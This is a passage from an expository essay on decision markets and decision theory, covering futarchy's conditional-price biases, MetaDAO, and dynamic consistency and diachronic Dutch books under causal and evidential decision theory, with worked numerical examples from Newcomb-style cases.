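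The manager can avoid randomising if she is willing to learn less. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that she could ask one expert for a recommendation instead of running a market. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer show which payments make such an adviser honest when the manager always follows the advice. Essentially, she must give or sell him shares in the project's success. Suppose a project finished on time is worth 100,000 to her and she gives the adviser 1% of it. If he thinks B has an 80% chance of finishing on time and A has a 70% chance, recommending B is worth 800 to him and recommending A is worth 700, so he recommends B.

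However, the adviser has no reason to reveal anything about A. The manager can find out how good he thinks B is by asking what a share is worth to him, drawing a price at random, and selling him the share at that price if it is below his answer. If he overstates the share's value, he may overpay, and if he understates it, he may miss a bargain. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the manager cannot reward him for more detail about B's likely results without giving him a reason to make a bad recommendation. If there are several advisers, none can be allowed to hold a position that profits from failure. This rules out the sale of B tickets that misled the manager, but ordinary markets rely on such sales to correct prices that are too high.

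### What the choice reveals

Even if no trader tries to influence the decision, the prices may be a bad guide. Tickets conditional on a choice count only in the circumstances that lead to that choice, as with the steward who could call off the race on soft ground. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives the example of a company whose chair may be about to fire its chief executive. The numbers here are illustrative. Shares will be worth 100 if he stays and 105 if a slightly better executive replaces him. But traders have credence 0.2 that the chair hates him. If she does, she will certainly fire him, and her other attacks on him will reduce the share price by 40 regardless of the firing. If she does not hate him, she will fire him with probability 0.25.

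The probability that she fires him is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and half of that comes from the case in which she hates him.

| | Chance that she hates him | Expected share price |
|---|---|---|
| Price given that she fires him | 0.5 | 105 − 0.5 × 40 = 85 |
| Price given that she keeps him | 0 | 100 |
| Effect of firing him, whatever her attitude | 0.2 | 105 − 0.2 × 40 = 97 |
| Effect of keeping him, whatever her attitude | 0.2 | 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 92 |

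The ticket that counts only if he is kept trades 15 higher than the one that counts only if he is fired, although firing him would raise the share price by 5 whether or not the chair hates him. Even traders who understand this will trade the firing ticket at 85 and the keeping ticket at 100, because anyone who paid 97 for the firing ticket would lose 12 on average whenever he was fired.

A chair who follows EDT should reject the market's advice, as should one who follows CDT. She knows whether she hates the executive. If she does not, she expects 105 from firing him and 100 from keeping him, and if she does, she expects 65 and 60. The prices mislead because the traders lack information that the chair will use. Many critics describe the problem as a conflict between EDT and CDT, since a market that chooses by conditional prices treats the choice as a sign, but the ordinary business examples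 do not depend on that dispute. The two theories would still disagree in a Newcomb case, where the agent has no such extra information.

Hanson's diagnosis is similar. His 2002 slides list "decision selection bias" among the problems, and in *Decision Selection Bias* he says that causal and conditional estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices do not contain. In his example, a board knows exactly what a company will be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. He gives a case where the average over the whole range favours dismissal but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive. He then varies the correlation between the two values and concludes that such reversals are rare. However, he assumes a particular shape for the traders' uncertainty, so the result does not show how often real boards would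 be misled.

To prevent the bias, he would let the decision-makers trade in the market, or base the decision directly on the prices. He would also announce when the decision will happen and measure prices over a short period, so traders need not worry that new information will come out before the decision.

### The argument about coins

Dynomight argues that letting the market decide does not solve the problem. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. When the market closes, the operator flips the coin with the higher price, pays 1 per ticket on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds the tickets on the other. Coin A is the better choice on present information. But a buyer of B tickets may expect others to find out which way B lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise,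 the operator will flip it, and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in which the organiser revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Dynomight, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, reports that traders bid B far above A, as predicted. If everyone is sure that the operator will act on the revelation, the early price U of a B ticket satisfies U = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U, so U = 1. The high early price did not harm the decision, because traders knew what coin B was by the close. Choosing by the final prices gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836.

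Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version. Each day a random number determines whether the market closes, the organiser reveals coin B, or nothing happens, with closing and revealing equally likely. Suppose B has the higher price. Then half the time the market closes first and the operator flips an unknown coin B, and half the time the revelation comes first:

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U), so U is about 0.74.

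Coin A still trades at 0.60. If the market closes before the revelation, the operator flips B, which is the worse coin given everything anyone knows.

This example also answers a comment on Dynomight's essay. The commenter accepts that people may overpay for an option that seems unlikely to win, but argues that they will stop before their own bids cause the market to choose it. Someone who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads might pay 0.45 for a ticket if the operator will flip it only at prices above 0.50. She would not push the price to 0.51, because the ticket is worth only 0.40 to her once the coin will be flipped. On this view, the prices of losing options are unreliable, but the market still picks the right winner. The argument holds for a coin that the operator will flip immediately, but it fails at 0.74, because a buyer who puts B in the lead still has a good chance of learning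 the truth in time to get a refund.

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He calls the flaw minor because it arises only when information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. If the date of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a separate market just before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. Traders would then no longer price coin B in the hope that someone will reveal it before the flip. This works for the coins, but it requires an organisation to know when it is about to decide and to keep relevant information from coming out between the pricing and the choice.

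Dynomight also offers a theorem that no change to the payouts can fix the problem if a price below some level always cancels the bets. Two sets of beliefs can agree about everything that happens when the bets go ahead but disagree about how the coin would land otherwise. Each ticket is worth the same under both, so the bettor bids the same either way, even though the overall probability of heads differs. Chen and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on the same fact about options that have no chance of being chosen.

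Their remedy therefore helps here as well. Return to the market in which the revelation always comes before the close, and let the operator flip the higher-priced coin with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With ordinary payments, the fair early price q of a B ticket satisfies

0.59 × 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.41 × 0.1 × q,

which gives about 0.93. If the operator divides each gain or loss by the chance that the flipped coin had, the 0.9 and the 0.1 disappear from the equation and q is 0.59. Coin B is now priced just below coin A, as it should be. The scaling gives more weight to the rare occasions on which the operator flips a coin that looks bad, and these are the occasions that ordinary conditional prices underrepresent.

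### Can a market create its own misleading signs?

In the examples of the chair and the coins, the extra information comes from outside the market. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can produce the same bias by themselves. Its main example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would waste money, but if traders believe a market would approve it only in good times, approval becomes a sign of good times.

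Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each with credence 0.5, and the statue reduces it by 5 in either case. If approval has probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad times, the prices are

- given approval: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 85, and
- given rejection: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60.

The market approves the statue by a margin of 25, even though building it only causes harm. By the same reasoning, a market would reject a useful bailout because approving one suggests that a crisis is coming.

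The 0.8 is hard to explain. If everyone can see at the close that the approval price is higher, approval is certain in good times and bad, so it is no longer a sign of either. The approval ticket is then worth 75 − 5 = 70. Rejection now has probability zero, and, as in de Finetti's theory, bets cannot correct a price whose condition never occurs. If traders believe that a rejection would mean bad times, the rejection ticket can stay at 60, and the city builds the statue although welfare would be 75 without it.

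A rich trader could profit by correcting such a belief, although the essay claims that nobody can. She could buy rejection tickets until their price passed 70. Her purchases would make the city reject the statue, and tickets that cost her between 60 and a little over 70 would be worth 75 on average. She would hesitate only if she suspected that the other traders knew something about the economy that she did not. The bronze bull is therefore a danger in a thin market, or in one where prices do not yet reflect traders' private information, but the essay does not show that it is the normal result.

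The essay's criticism of small amounts of randomising is stronger. If a coin toss replaces the market's decision in 5% of cases, the probability of approval in good times falls only from 0.8 to 0.785, and the margin in favour of the statue from 25 to 23.5. With ordinary payments, the coin would have to decide about 83% of cases before the market stopped favouring the statue. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept, which does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. He expects this to give good estimates for rejection, but grants that the estimates for adoption may remain biased. A reader replied that the tickets would also have to be void unless the random device made the decision, and the calculation for the statue supports this.

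In 2006, Hanson described tickets that count only when chance decides the policy. The organisation rolls two dice, and a coin decides the policy only if both dice show one. Traders look at the prices for that case, where they can infer nothing from the choice because a coin made it. According to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, such prices are cheap to manipulate. Suppose a bad contractor wants a government contract, the tickets count in 1% of cases, and otherwise officials follow the higher price 80% of the time. By propping up its own price, the contractor wins the contract in 0.99 × 0.8 = 79.2% of cases and loses its stake in only 0.5%, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value.

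Inverse weighting would remove most of this advantage. If the market multiplied gains and losses by 200 in the 0.5% of cases, the contractor could afford a stake of only 0.79 times the value of the contract, and honest traders would earn enough to make betting against it worthwhile. So the essay's claim that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and let people act on it is too strong. But the contractor might still find manipulation profitable because it wants the contract itself, and Chen and colleagues' model excludes such outside interests.

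### Evidence from markets in use

The main working example is MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain that launched in November 2023. It serves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds through software and tradable tokens. Each proposal has one market for the case in which it passes and one for the case in which it fails, and the software carries out the proposal if the price in the first market is higher, according to BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check*. Such markets have already forced funds to be liquidated and tokens to be destroyed against founders' wishes. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published by the investment firm Galaxy in October 2026, reported that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. Hanson has an interest in their success, since Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* records that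 MetaDAO engaged him as an adviser for 0.1% of its token supply.

These figures show that people will trust decision markets with money, but not whether the markets chose well, because nobody observes what a token would have been worth under the rejected option. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to write a proposal so that its "pass" token trades higher without the proposal creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers must still screen proposals. Even the critic of the bronze bull accepts that futarchy may suit cryptocurrencies, where a token's value depends largely on confidence. If approving a confident gesture raises the price by itself, the approval is a cause of the higher price as well as a sign of it.

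In an older case, Ford ran internal markets in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if the company tested it. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that tickets at low and intermediate prices were much too expensive. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign that managers knew something good about it. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned from Ford that some of these features never reached customers, and that the company may have refunded the tickets instead of settling them at zero. If so, the prices may look too high only because void bets were recorded as losing ones.

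## Checking a plan against the choices made later

The manager hiring one of two developers had a best plan before the traders acted, which was to choose at random, but this was no longer her best choice once the market had closed. An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best beforehand matches the choices it later judges best, so the manager is dynamically inconsistent.

A plan here gives one act for each point at which the agent will have to choose. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, separates several ways of comparing plans with choices, and his earlier post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses another, which comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Three of them matter most:

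- Carrying out: if the agent could rationally pick a plan as a whole, it can also rationally make each of the plan's choices when the time comes.
- Continuing: if the agent could rationally pick a plan at the start, then after it has done the first part it could still rationally pick the rest.
- No better plan: the agent does not make a series of choices when it knows in advance that some other identifiable series would leave it better off.

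### Agents that change their minds

Preferences that violate the sure-thing principle can lead an agent to abandon its plans. In the urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, many people gamble on green when red pays nothing, but take the certain £1,000 when red also pays £1,000. Suppose someone first announces whether the ball is red. If it is not, the agent chooses between £1,000 for certain and a 19 in 20 chance of £1,200. This choice is the same whatever red would have paid, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must choose the same way in both cases and abandon one of its two plans. If it always takes the certain £1,000, it abandons its plan to gamble when red pays nothing.

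A myopic agent sets out to gamble without foreseeing that it will change its mind and take the safe money. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choice and considers only plans that it expects to follow. Since it knows it will take the safe money, it might pay a small fee beforehand to remove that option. A resolute agent gambles because it planned to, although it would take the safe money if it faced the same choice with no earlier plan.

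According to Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (1997), Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent that keeps to its plans and disregards everything that can no longer happen must, in essence, maximise expected utility. People with the urn preferences therefore cannot do both. Most theorists who defend such preferences favour keeping to plans (resoluteness), but then states the agent has ruled out still affect its decisions.

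In Wakker's own example, a coin toss sends an agent to one of two choices. The first offers $40, a 50% chance of $100 or a 50% chance of $112. The second offers $40 or a 50% chance of $100. The agent's favourite plan is to gamble at both, taking the $112 gamble at the first. Its next favourite is to take $40 at both, because no other plan is free of risk. The coin sends the agent to the first choice, where the $112 gamble turns out to be unavailable. If the agent still intends to gamble at the second choice, it should now take the $100 gamble. If it makes a new plan for both choices, it should take the $40. Wakker argues for making a new plan, but either way the agent's decision depends on what it would have done at a choice it will never face.

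An expected utility maximiser doesn't have this difficulty as long as its choices don't affect the states. After the announcement, it can ignore the red ball for the same reason that it could ignore the red column beforehand.

### Prices before and after learning

An agent that trades over time also needs a plan for setting its prices. The argument for the ratio formula left open what the agent should pay for A after learning E, because every price in the argument belongs to a single time, as *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) stresses. The usual answer is conditionalization. When the agent learns E and nothing more, its new credences should equal its old credences conditional on E.

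David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for this rule, and the philosopher Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose P(E) = 0.5 and the agent prices A given E at 0.60, but it will price A at only 0.50 if it learns E. The bookmaker makes two trades now and another if E happens:

| | A and E | E without A | No E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now: agent buys the ticket on A given E at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
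| Now: agent buys 0.1 of a ticket on E for 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| After E: agent sells a ticket on A at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If E happens, the agent has bought at 0.60 and sold at 0.50, so it is down 0.10 whether or not A is true. The small bet on E spreads this loss so that the agent loses the same amount whether or not E happens. That amount is P(E) times the difference between its conditional price and its later price. If the later price is higher than the conditional price, the bookmaker reverses the trades. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences obey the probability axioms and who conditionalizes.

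The bookmaker must know in advance the agent's rule for changing its prices. If the later price might be either 0.50 or 0.70, he cannot tell whether to begin by selling the conditional ticket or by buying it. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that an agent can therefore escape the bookmaker's strategy by not announcing a rule. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) accepts this and treats announced rules as a convention of well-run laboratories. So the argument counts against following a rule other than conditionalization, but not against having no rule.

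It also makes assumptions about what the agent can learn. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* states the theorem for an agent who learns exactly one proposition from a finite list. Exactly one proposition on the list must be true, and each has a positive probability beforehand. Suppose an informant sometimes reports E and sometimes keeps quiet. If E happens and the informant says nothing, the bookmaker has no second trade to make, and the agent gains 0.45 if A is true. When the informant does report E, conditionalizing on E alone would also be a mistake, because the agent has learned that the informant spoke, which may itself be evidence about A.

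The agent also must not forget. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) repeats an example by Christopher Hitchcock. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with no memory on Tuesday of having woken before. Suppose that on waking her credence in tails is 2/3. She pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays 30 on heads, and 20 on Monday for one that pays 30 on tails. Either way, she pays 35 and gets back 30. But a bookmaker who sells the second ticket only on Monday knows what day it is, and Beauty doesn't. If he were as ignorant as she is, he would sell it to her each time she woke. On tails she would then pay 55 and collect 60.

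### Extending the argument

Rescorla uses Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability to extend the theorem and its converse to evidence with probability zero, such as the exact value of a continuous quantity. He presents these results only as theorems, because many philosophers doubt that exposure to a loss shows anything wrong with a belief.

The size of the loss can also measure how incoherent the agent is. Suppose the agent in the table prices A at 0.20 if E does not happen, both now and later. Its present price for A is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, but the average of its later prices is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35. The gap of 0.05 equals the sure loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) applies this comparison to predictive models. Let D be the largest gap, over all events, between the present probability and the average later one. The largest sure loss that any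 set of trades can impose on the model is D / (1 + D) of its wealth, or 4.8% when D is 0.05.

In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani consider agents that learn from noisy signals and may be wrong about how noisy the signals are. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in A, and a test for A is right 60% of the time, but the agent believes the test is right 90% of the time. After a positive result, the agent will pay 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and after a negative result it will sell one for 0.10. If A is true, the test is positive with probability 0.6, so the agent's expected result is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.90 = −0.30. If A is false, the expected result is also −0.30.

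This agent loses on average in either state, though it may gain on any one occasion. Catonini and Lanzani show that an agent with wrong beliefs about its signals is open to such average losses even if it updates perfectly. They also show that perfect updating still protects it from a sure loss, unless it believes in states that the signal has ruled out. An average loss is weaker evidence of incoherence than a sure loss, because the bookmaker profits by knowing more about the test than the agent does. The agent is mistaken about the test but does not contradict itself.

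### A principle that goes too far

In 1984 van Fraassen used the same trades to argue for a much less plausible principle, which he called Reflection. It requires an agent's credence in H, given that its later credence in H will be r, to be r. Suppose a driver on her way to a party thinks there is a 50% chance that she will later be 90% confident that she is fit to drive. She also thinks that if this happens, drink will have caused the confidence, and the real chance that she is fit will be only 50%. Her present opinion is the sensible one, but it violates Reflection. She will sell a ticket on "fit to drive" now for 0.50, void unless she becomes that confident, and will buy it back for 0.90 if she does. With a suitable bet on whether she becomes that confident, she loses 0.20 whatever happens.

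Many philosophers conclude that something must be wrong with Dutch books over time. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies that the driver does not face a sure loss, because the bookmaker has to recognise when her credence reaches 0.90. If he fails to notice and she is not fit to drive, she keeps the 0.50 and wins 0.20 on the other bet. In Lewis's argument, the bookmaker does not need to know what the agent believes, because the later trade depends on E.

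Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, find that the outcome depends on why an agent violates Reflection. In their example, an agent will learn the result of a fair coin toss if it lands heads, but her credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the bookmaker buys a heads ticket from her at 0.50. If she still prices heads at 0.50 afterwards, he sells her two heads tickets at that price. She loses 0.50 either way. An agent who knows her own credences should see that a price of 0.50 means tails. If she doesn't know them, she can learn them from her posted price, provided she knows that she prices by her credences. She then either corrects herself or remains open to the loss. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such an agent can safely keep violating Reflection only if the link between her credences and her actions is unreliable, or if the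 bookmaker must fix all his offers beforehand.

The driver's case shows that a loss across an earlier and a later trade does not prove the earlier trade was a mistake, because the fault may lie entirely with the person who makes the later one.

### Paying to remove an option

So far the agent's acts have not influenced the states. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can want to restrict its later choice even though it learns nothing unexpected and its tastes never change.

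In the version with a 95% reliable predictor and £1,000,000 at stake, a CDT agent can expect, before the forecast, to take both boxes, which is worth £51,000 to it. If it could irrevocably commit itself to taking only the opaque box, the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box with probability 0.95, for an expected £950,000. By its own standards, the agent should therefore pay up to £899,000 for the commitment. Once the predictor has acted, the same commitment would only cost the agent the £1,000 in the transparent box, so it would pay up to £1,000 to avoid being committed. An EDT agent doesn't need the commitment, because it will take one box anyway.

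EDT loses this advantage if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million inside. An EDT agent that sees the million is certain the money is there, whether it takes one box or both. Taking both is worth £1,001,000 and taking only the large box is worth £1,000,000, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty. Beforehand, both EDT and CDT agents would pay about £899,000 to commit themselves to taking one box.

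Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of such binding. The agent might have an extra act available, such as signing a contract that settles the later choice, or it might have the willpower to carry out whatever it has planned. An agent that always follows its decision theory gets richer only with the extra act, because willpower alone will not lead it to perform a planned act that the theory forbids.

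Whether an agent would want to commit in advance depends on the predictor's policy as well as the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's Revenge, a case Schwarz discusses, the predictor gives the million to agents disposed to take both boxes. The CDT agent therefore gets the million, and the one-boxer would gain by committing to take both boxes.

### Insurance against a wrong prediction

CDT's plans and choices can also come apart after the predictor has acted. In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take one box. After choosing, but before seeing inside, the agent must bet on the forecast. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. In Schwarz's variant the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor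 infallibly foresees whether the agent will take one box, take both or toss, but not how the coin will land. These are the total payoffs, with expected values in the rows for the coin:

| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |
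| Toss, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose first that the agent can settle both choices at once. If it is sure to take one box, the forecast was "one box", and taking both boxes while betting "inaccurate" looks better than either plan with one box, at $175. If it is sure to take both, the forecast was "both boxes", and taking one box while betting "inaccurate" looks better, at $75. Only tossing the coin and betting "inaccurate" is ratifiable, because the two forecasts are then equally likely, the plan is worth (125 + 25) / 2 = $75, and no other plan is worth more.

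Suppose the agent now makes the choices one at a time. After taking one box, it is certain that the forecast was accurate, so it bets "accurate". Because it knows it will bet this way, it can rationally take one box. It expects $125 from doing so, whereas taking both boxes and then betting "accurate" would yield $25, and tossing the coin would yield no more than $125. Taking both boxes is also ratifiable, with an expected payoff of $25, and so is tossing the coin, with an expected payoff of $75.

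Which of these the agent may do depends on the version of CDT. Schwarz calls the theory permissive if it allows every ratifiable option. He prefers best-equilibrium CDT, which allows only the best of them, here taking one box and betting "accurate". An agent following best-equilibrium CDT could not rationally have picked this combination as a plan, and it cannot rationally carry out the plan it would have picked. But it gets $125 instead of $75. The predictor leaves better options for an agent that decides one step at a time, so this agent should not bind itself to a plan even if it can.

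A different case breaks the requirement about continuing. An agent may press a first button and then a second, and an infallible predictor has wired them according to its forecast:

| Plan | Forecast: first button only | Any other forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press the first only | $12 | $0 |
| Press the second only | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. Pressing only the first is not ratifiable, because an agent sure of doing that would expect $15 from pressing neither. But once the agent has pressed the first button, it can no longer choose to press neither. Stopping there is now ratifiable and worth $12, while pressing the second is worth $10. An agent following best-equilibrium CDT therefore abandons the plan halfway, although nothing unexpected has happened.

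Permissive CDT lets the agent press the second button. Schwarz proves that this holds in general. If a plan is ratifiable, meaning that it is best on the supposition that the agent will follow it, it is also best among the plans that begin in the same way. The rest of the plan is therefore still ratifiable after the agent has carried out the first part. To prove that each single choice is ratifiable too, he needs further assumptions, mainly that the agent can foresee what it would do later if it took each of the acts now available.

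| Requirement | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out | Holds if the agent can foresee its later choices | Fails in the insurance case with a coin |
| Continuing | Holds | Fails with the two buttons |
| No better plan | Fails in the insurance case | Fails in the insurance case |

Both versions fail the last requirement because they allow the agent to take one box and bet "accurate". Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" pays $50 more whatever the forecast was.

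### When EDT keeps to its plans

In the insurance case, an EDT agent's highest-value plan is to take one box and bet "accurate", which has a value of $125. The agent makes the same choices when it makes them one at a time.

There is a general reason for this. Write o for something the agent might observe before it chooses, and V(a | o) for the value EDT gives to act a after that observation. Suppose the payoffs may depend on the acts the agent actually takes, but not on its policy, meaning what it would have done in situations that do not arise. The value of a plan beforehand is then

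Σ P(o) × V(plan(o) | o),

where plan(o) is the act that the plan prescribes after o. The act for each observation appears in only one term, and P(o) doesn't depend on the plan. The agent therefore makes the whole sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible, which is what it will do when it gets there. The condition allows the original Newcomb problem, where the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing and the payoff depends on the act it really performs.

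With transparent boxes the condition fails, because what the agent would do on seeing the million affects how likely it is to see the million. Counterfactual mugging is also excluded, because what the agent would do in one outcome affects its payoff in the other. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks the agent for 100. On heads it pays the agent 10,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. After tails, the agent knows that it will get nothing for its 100 and refuses. Parfit's hitchhiker is similar, in that a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects her to pay him once she is safely in town.

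An agent who follows EDT can also pay when she would have planned to refuse. In XOR blackmail, an infallible and honest forecaster writes to a homeowner who follows EDT and demands 1,000. He sends the letter only if either her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000, or she will pay, but not both. When she reads it, she reasons that there are no termites if she pays and that there are if she refuses, so she pays. But her policy has no effect on whether there are termites. If the probability of termites is 0.01, a policy of paying means she gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and it costs her 990 on average. Beforehand, she would spend up to 990 to make herself unable to pay.

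The formula also assumes that the agent conditionalizes and does not forget, and that its acts are evidence only about the situation in which it performs them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, 2015) found that EDT extends to sequences of acts in two natural ways and CDT in only one. An EDT agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence. These two versions can recommend different acts if later acts also carry information, so a claim that EDT is consistent must specify the version.

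### Is inconsistency a fault without a sure loss?

The CDT agent that pays for a commitment before Newcomb's problem does not suffer a Dutch book, because it pays a large sum and expects a larger one in return. In the insurance case with a coin, the inconsistent agent even does better than it would by choosing a plan. So neither agent fails if the test is whether the agent is exploited.

Ahmed thinks this is still a problem for CDT. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that one should not choose an act while knowing that another would have paid more. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences, and in the insurance case CDT violates it for sequences. Schwarz replies that an agent deciding now does not control its later choices, and should treat them as it would another person's. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma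 know of a pair of choices that would have been better for both, but neither could have brought it about alone. Schwarz therefore thinks it is "not obvious" that the inconsistency is a flaw. His reply is convincing for an agent that cannot bind itself. But it requires the agent to treat its later self like a stranger, which some people will count as a reason to reject the theory.

Hedden (2012) goes further in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, arguing that an agent's options at any time are only the decisions it can make at that time, so a sequence of acts cannot itself be rational or irrational. On this view, even a sure loss over time does not show that the agent is irrational, so Lewis's argument for conditionalization fails along with van Fraassen's for Reflection.

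One way to excuse bad results over time is to blame the agent's inability to bind herself to a plan. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne do this for a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one. The pieces are worth 1 in total, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she could stop after some finite number. Meacham objects to the general excuse, which he thinks fails for reasons similar to those that undermine an earlier defence of decision theories that appealed to randomised acts. The excuse also seems too easy, since Eve needs advice precisely because she cannot bind herself.

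It helps to ask whether the agent would still lose money if it foresaw the loss. A sophisticated agent that knew about all three trades in Lewis's argument could decline the first two, even though it considers each fair. The argument then shows that the agent's prices conflict, but not that it must lose money. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* claims a stronger result for an EDT agent in the paper's version of Beauty's case. The bookmaker needs to know no more than Beauty does, and she accepts the losing bets even if she fully understands the game.

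Gallow raised a comparable case against CDT in a comment on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box the agent will end up with, $100 in the next, and a bill for $100 in the one before. Let x be the agent's credence that it will keep the box it has picked. Under CDT, keeping the box is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is better by $40 for every value of x, so the agent pays $60 for an empty box it could have had for free. The agent can foresee this but cannot avoid it, because it will pay to exchange whichever box it picks first.

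Schwarz answers that no box is ratifiable, so the agent cannot rationally choose one and must remain undecided or randomise. If the predictor cannot foresee how the indecision ends, each forecast is equally likely, and the agent should keep its box. If the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz grants that the agent has to exchange its box and calls the case "still worrying".

Such losses are hard to blame on the agent's inability to bind itself, since it could have avoided them by keeping its money. But they do not automatically favour EDT. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz‑Serafinowicz, 2023) notes that both theories can recommend turning down free information when looking is itself a bad sign. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024)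 argues that, under the assumptions that make the two theories inconsistent over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also inconsistent over time.

Inconsistency alone is therefore a poor reason for preferring one theory to another, and critics of CDT have looked for sure losses instead. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) traces these losses to a change in which evidence the agent treats as relevant. While choosing, a CDT agent ignores what its act indicates about things the act does not cause, but after choosing it uses that same evidence in its next decision. A bookmaker can try to exploit this change by buying back a conditional bet at the moment of choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose another method, which is to charge the agent to opt out of a later offer.

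## Testing an agent by selling it a conditional bet and buying it back

A CDT agent can agree that taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, and can price a conditional ticket on that basis, yet ignore that evidence when it chooses. It can therefore value an act in two ways. The causal expectation of an act a, E(U | do(a)), is the utility the agent expects if it brings a about. The conditional expectation, E(U | a), is the utility it expects on learning that it does a. Abram Demski has given two arguments that an agent loses money if these values differ. He uses "CDT" for any theory that evaluates each act by what would happen if the agent did it, whether or not the theory explains "would" by physical causes.

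### A ticket on escaping Death

Demski's first argument, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses a story from Gibbard and Harper (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in. The book is based on predictions of where people will go, and we suppose it is never wrong.

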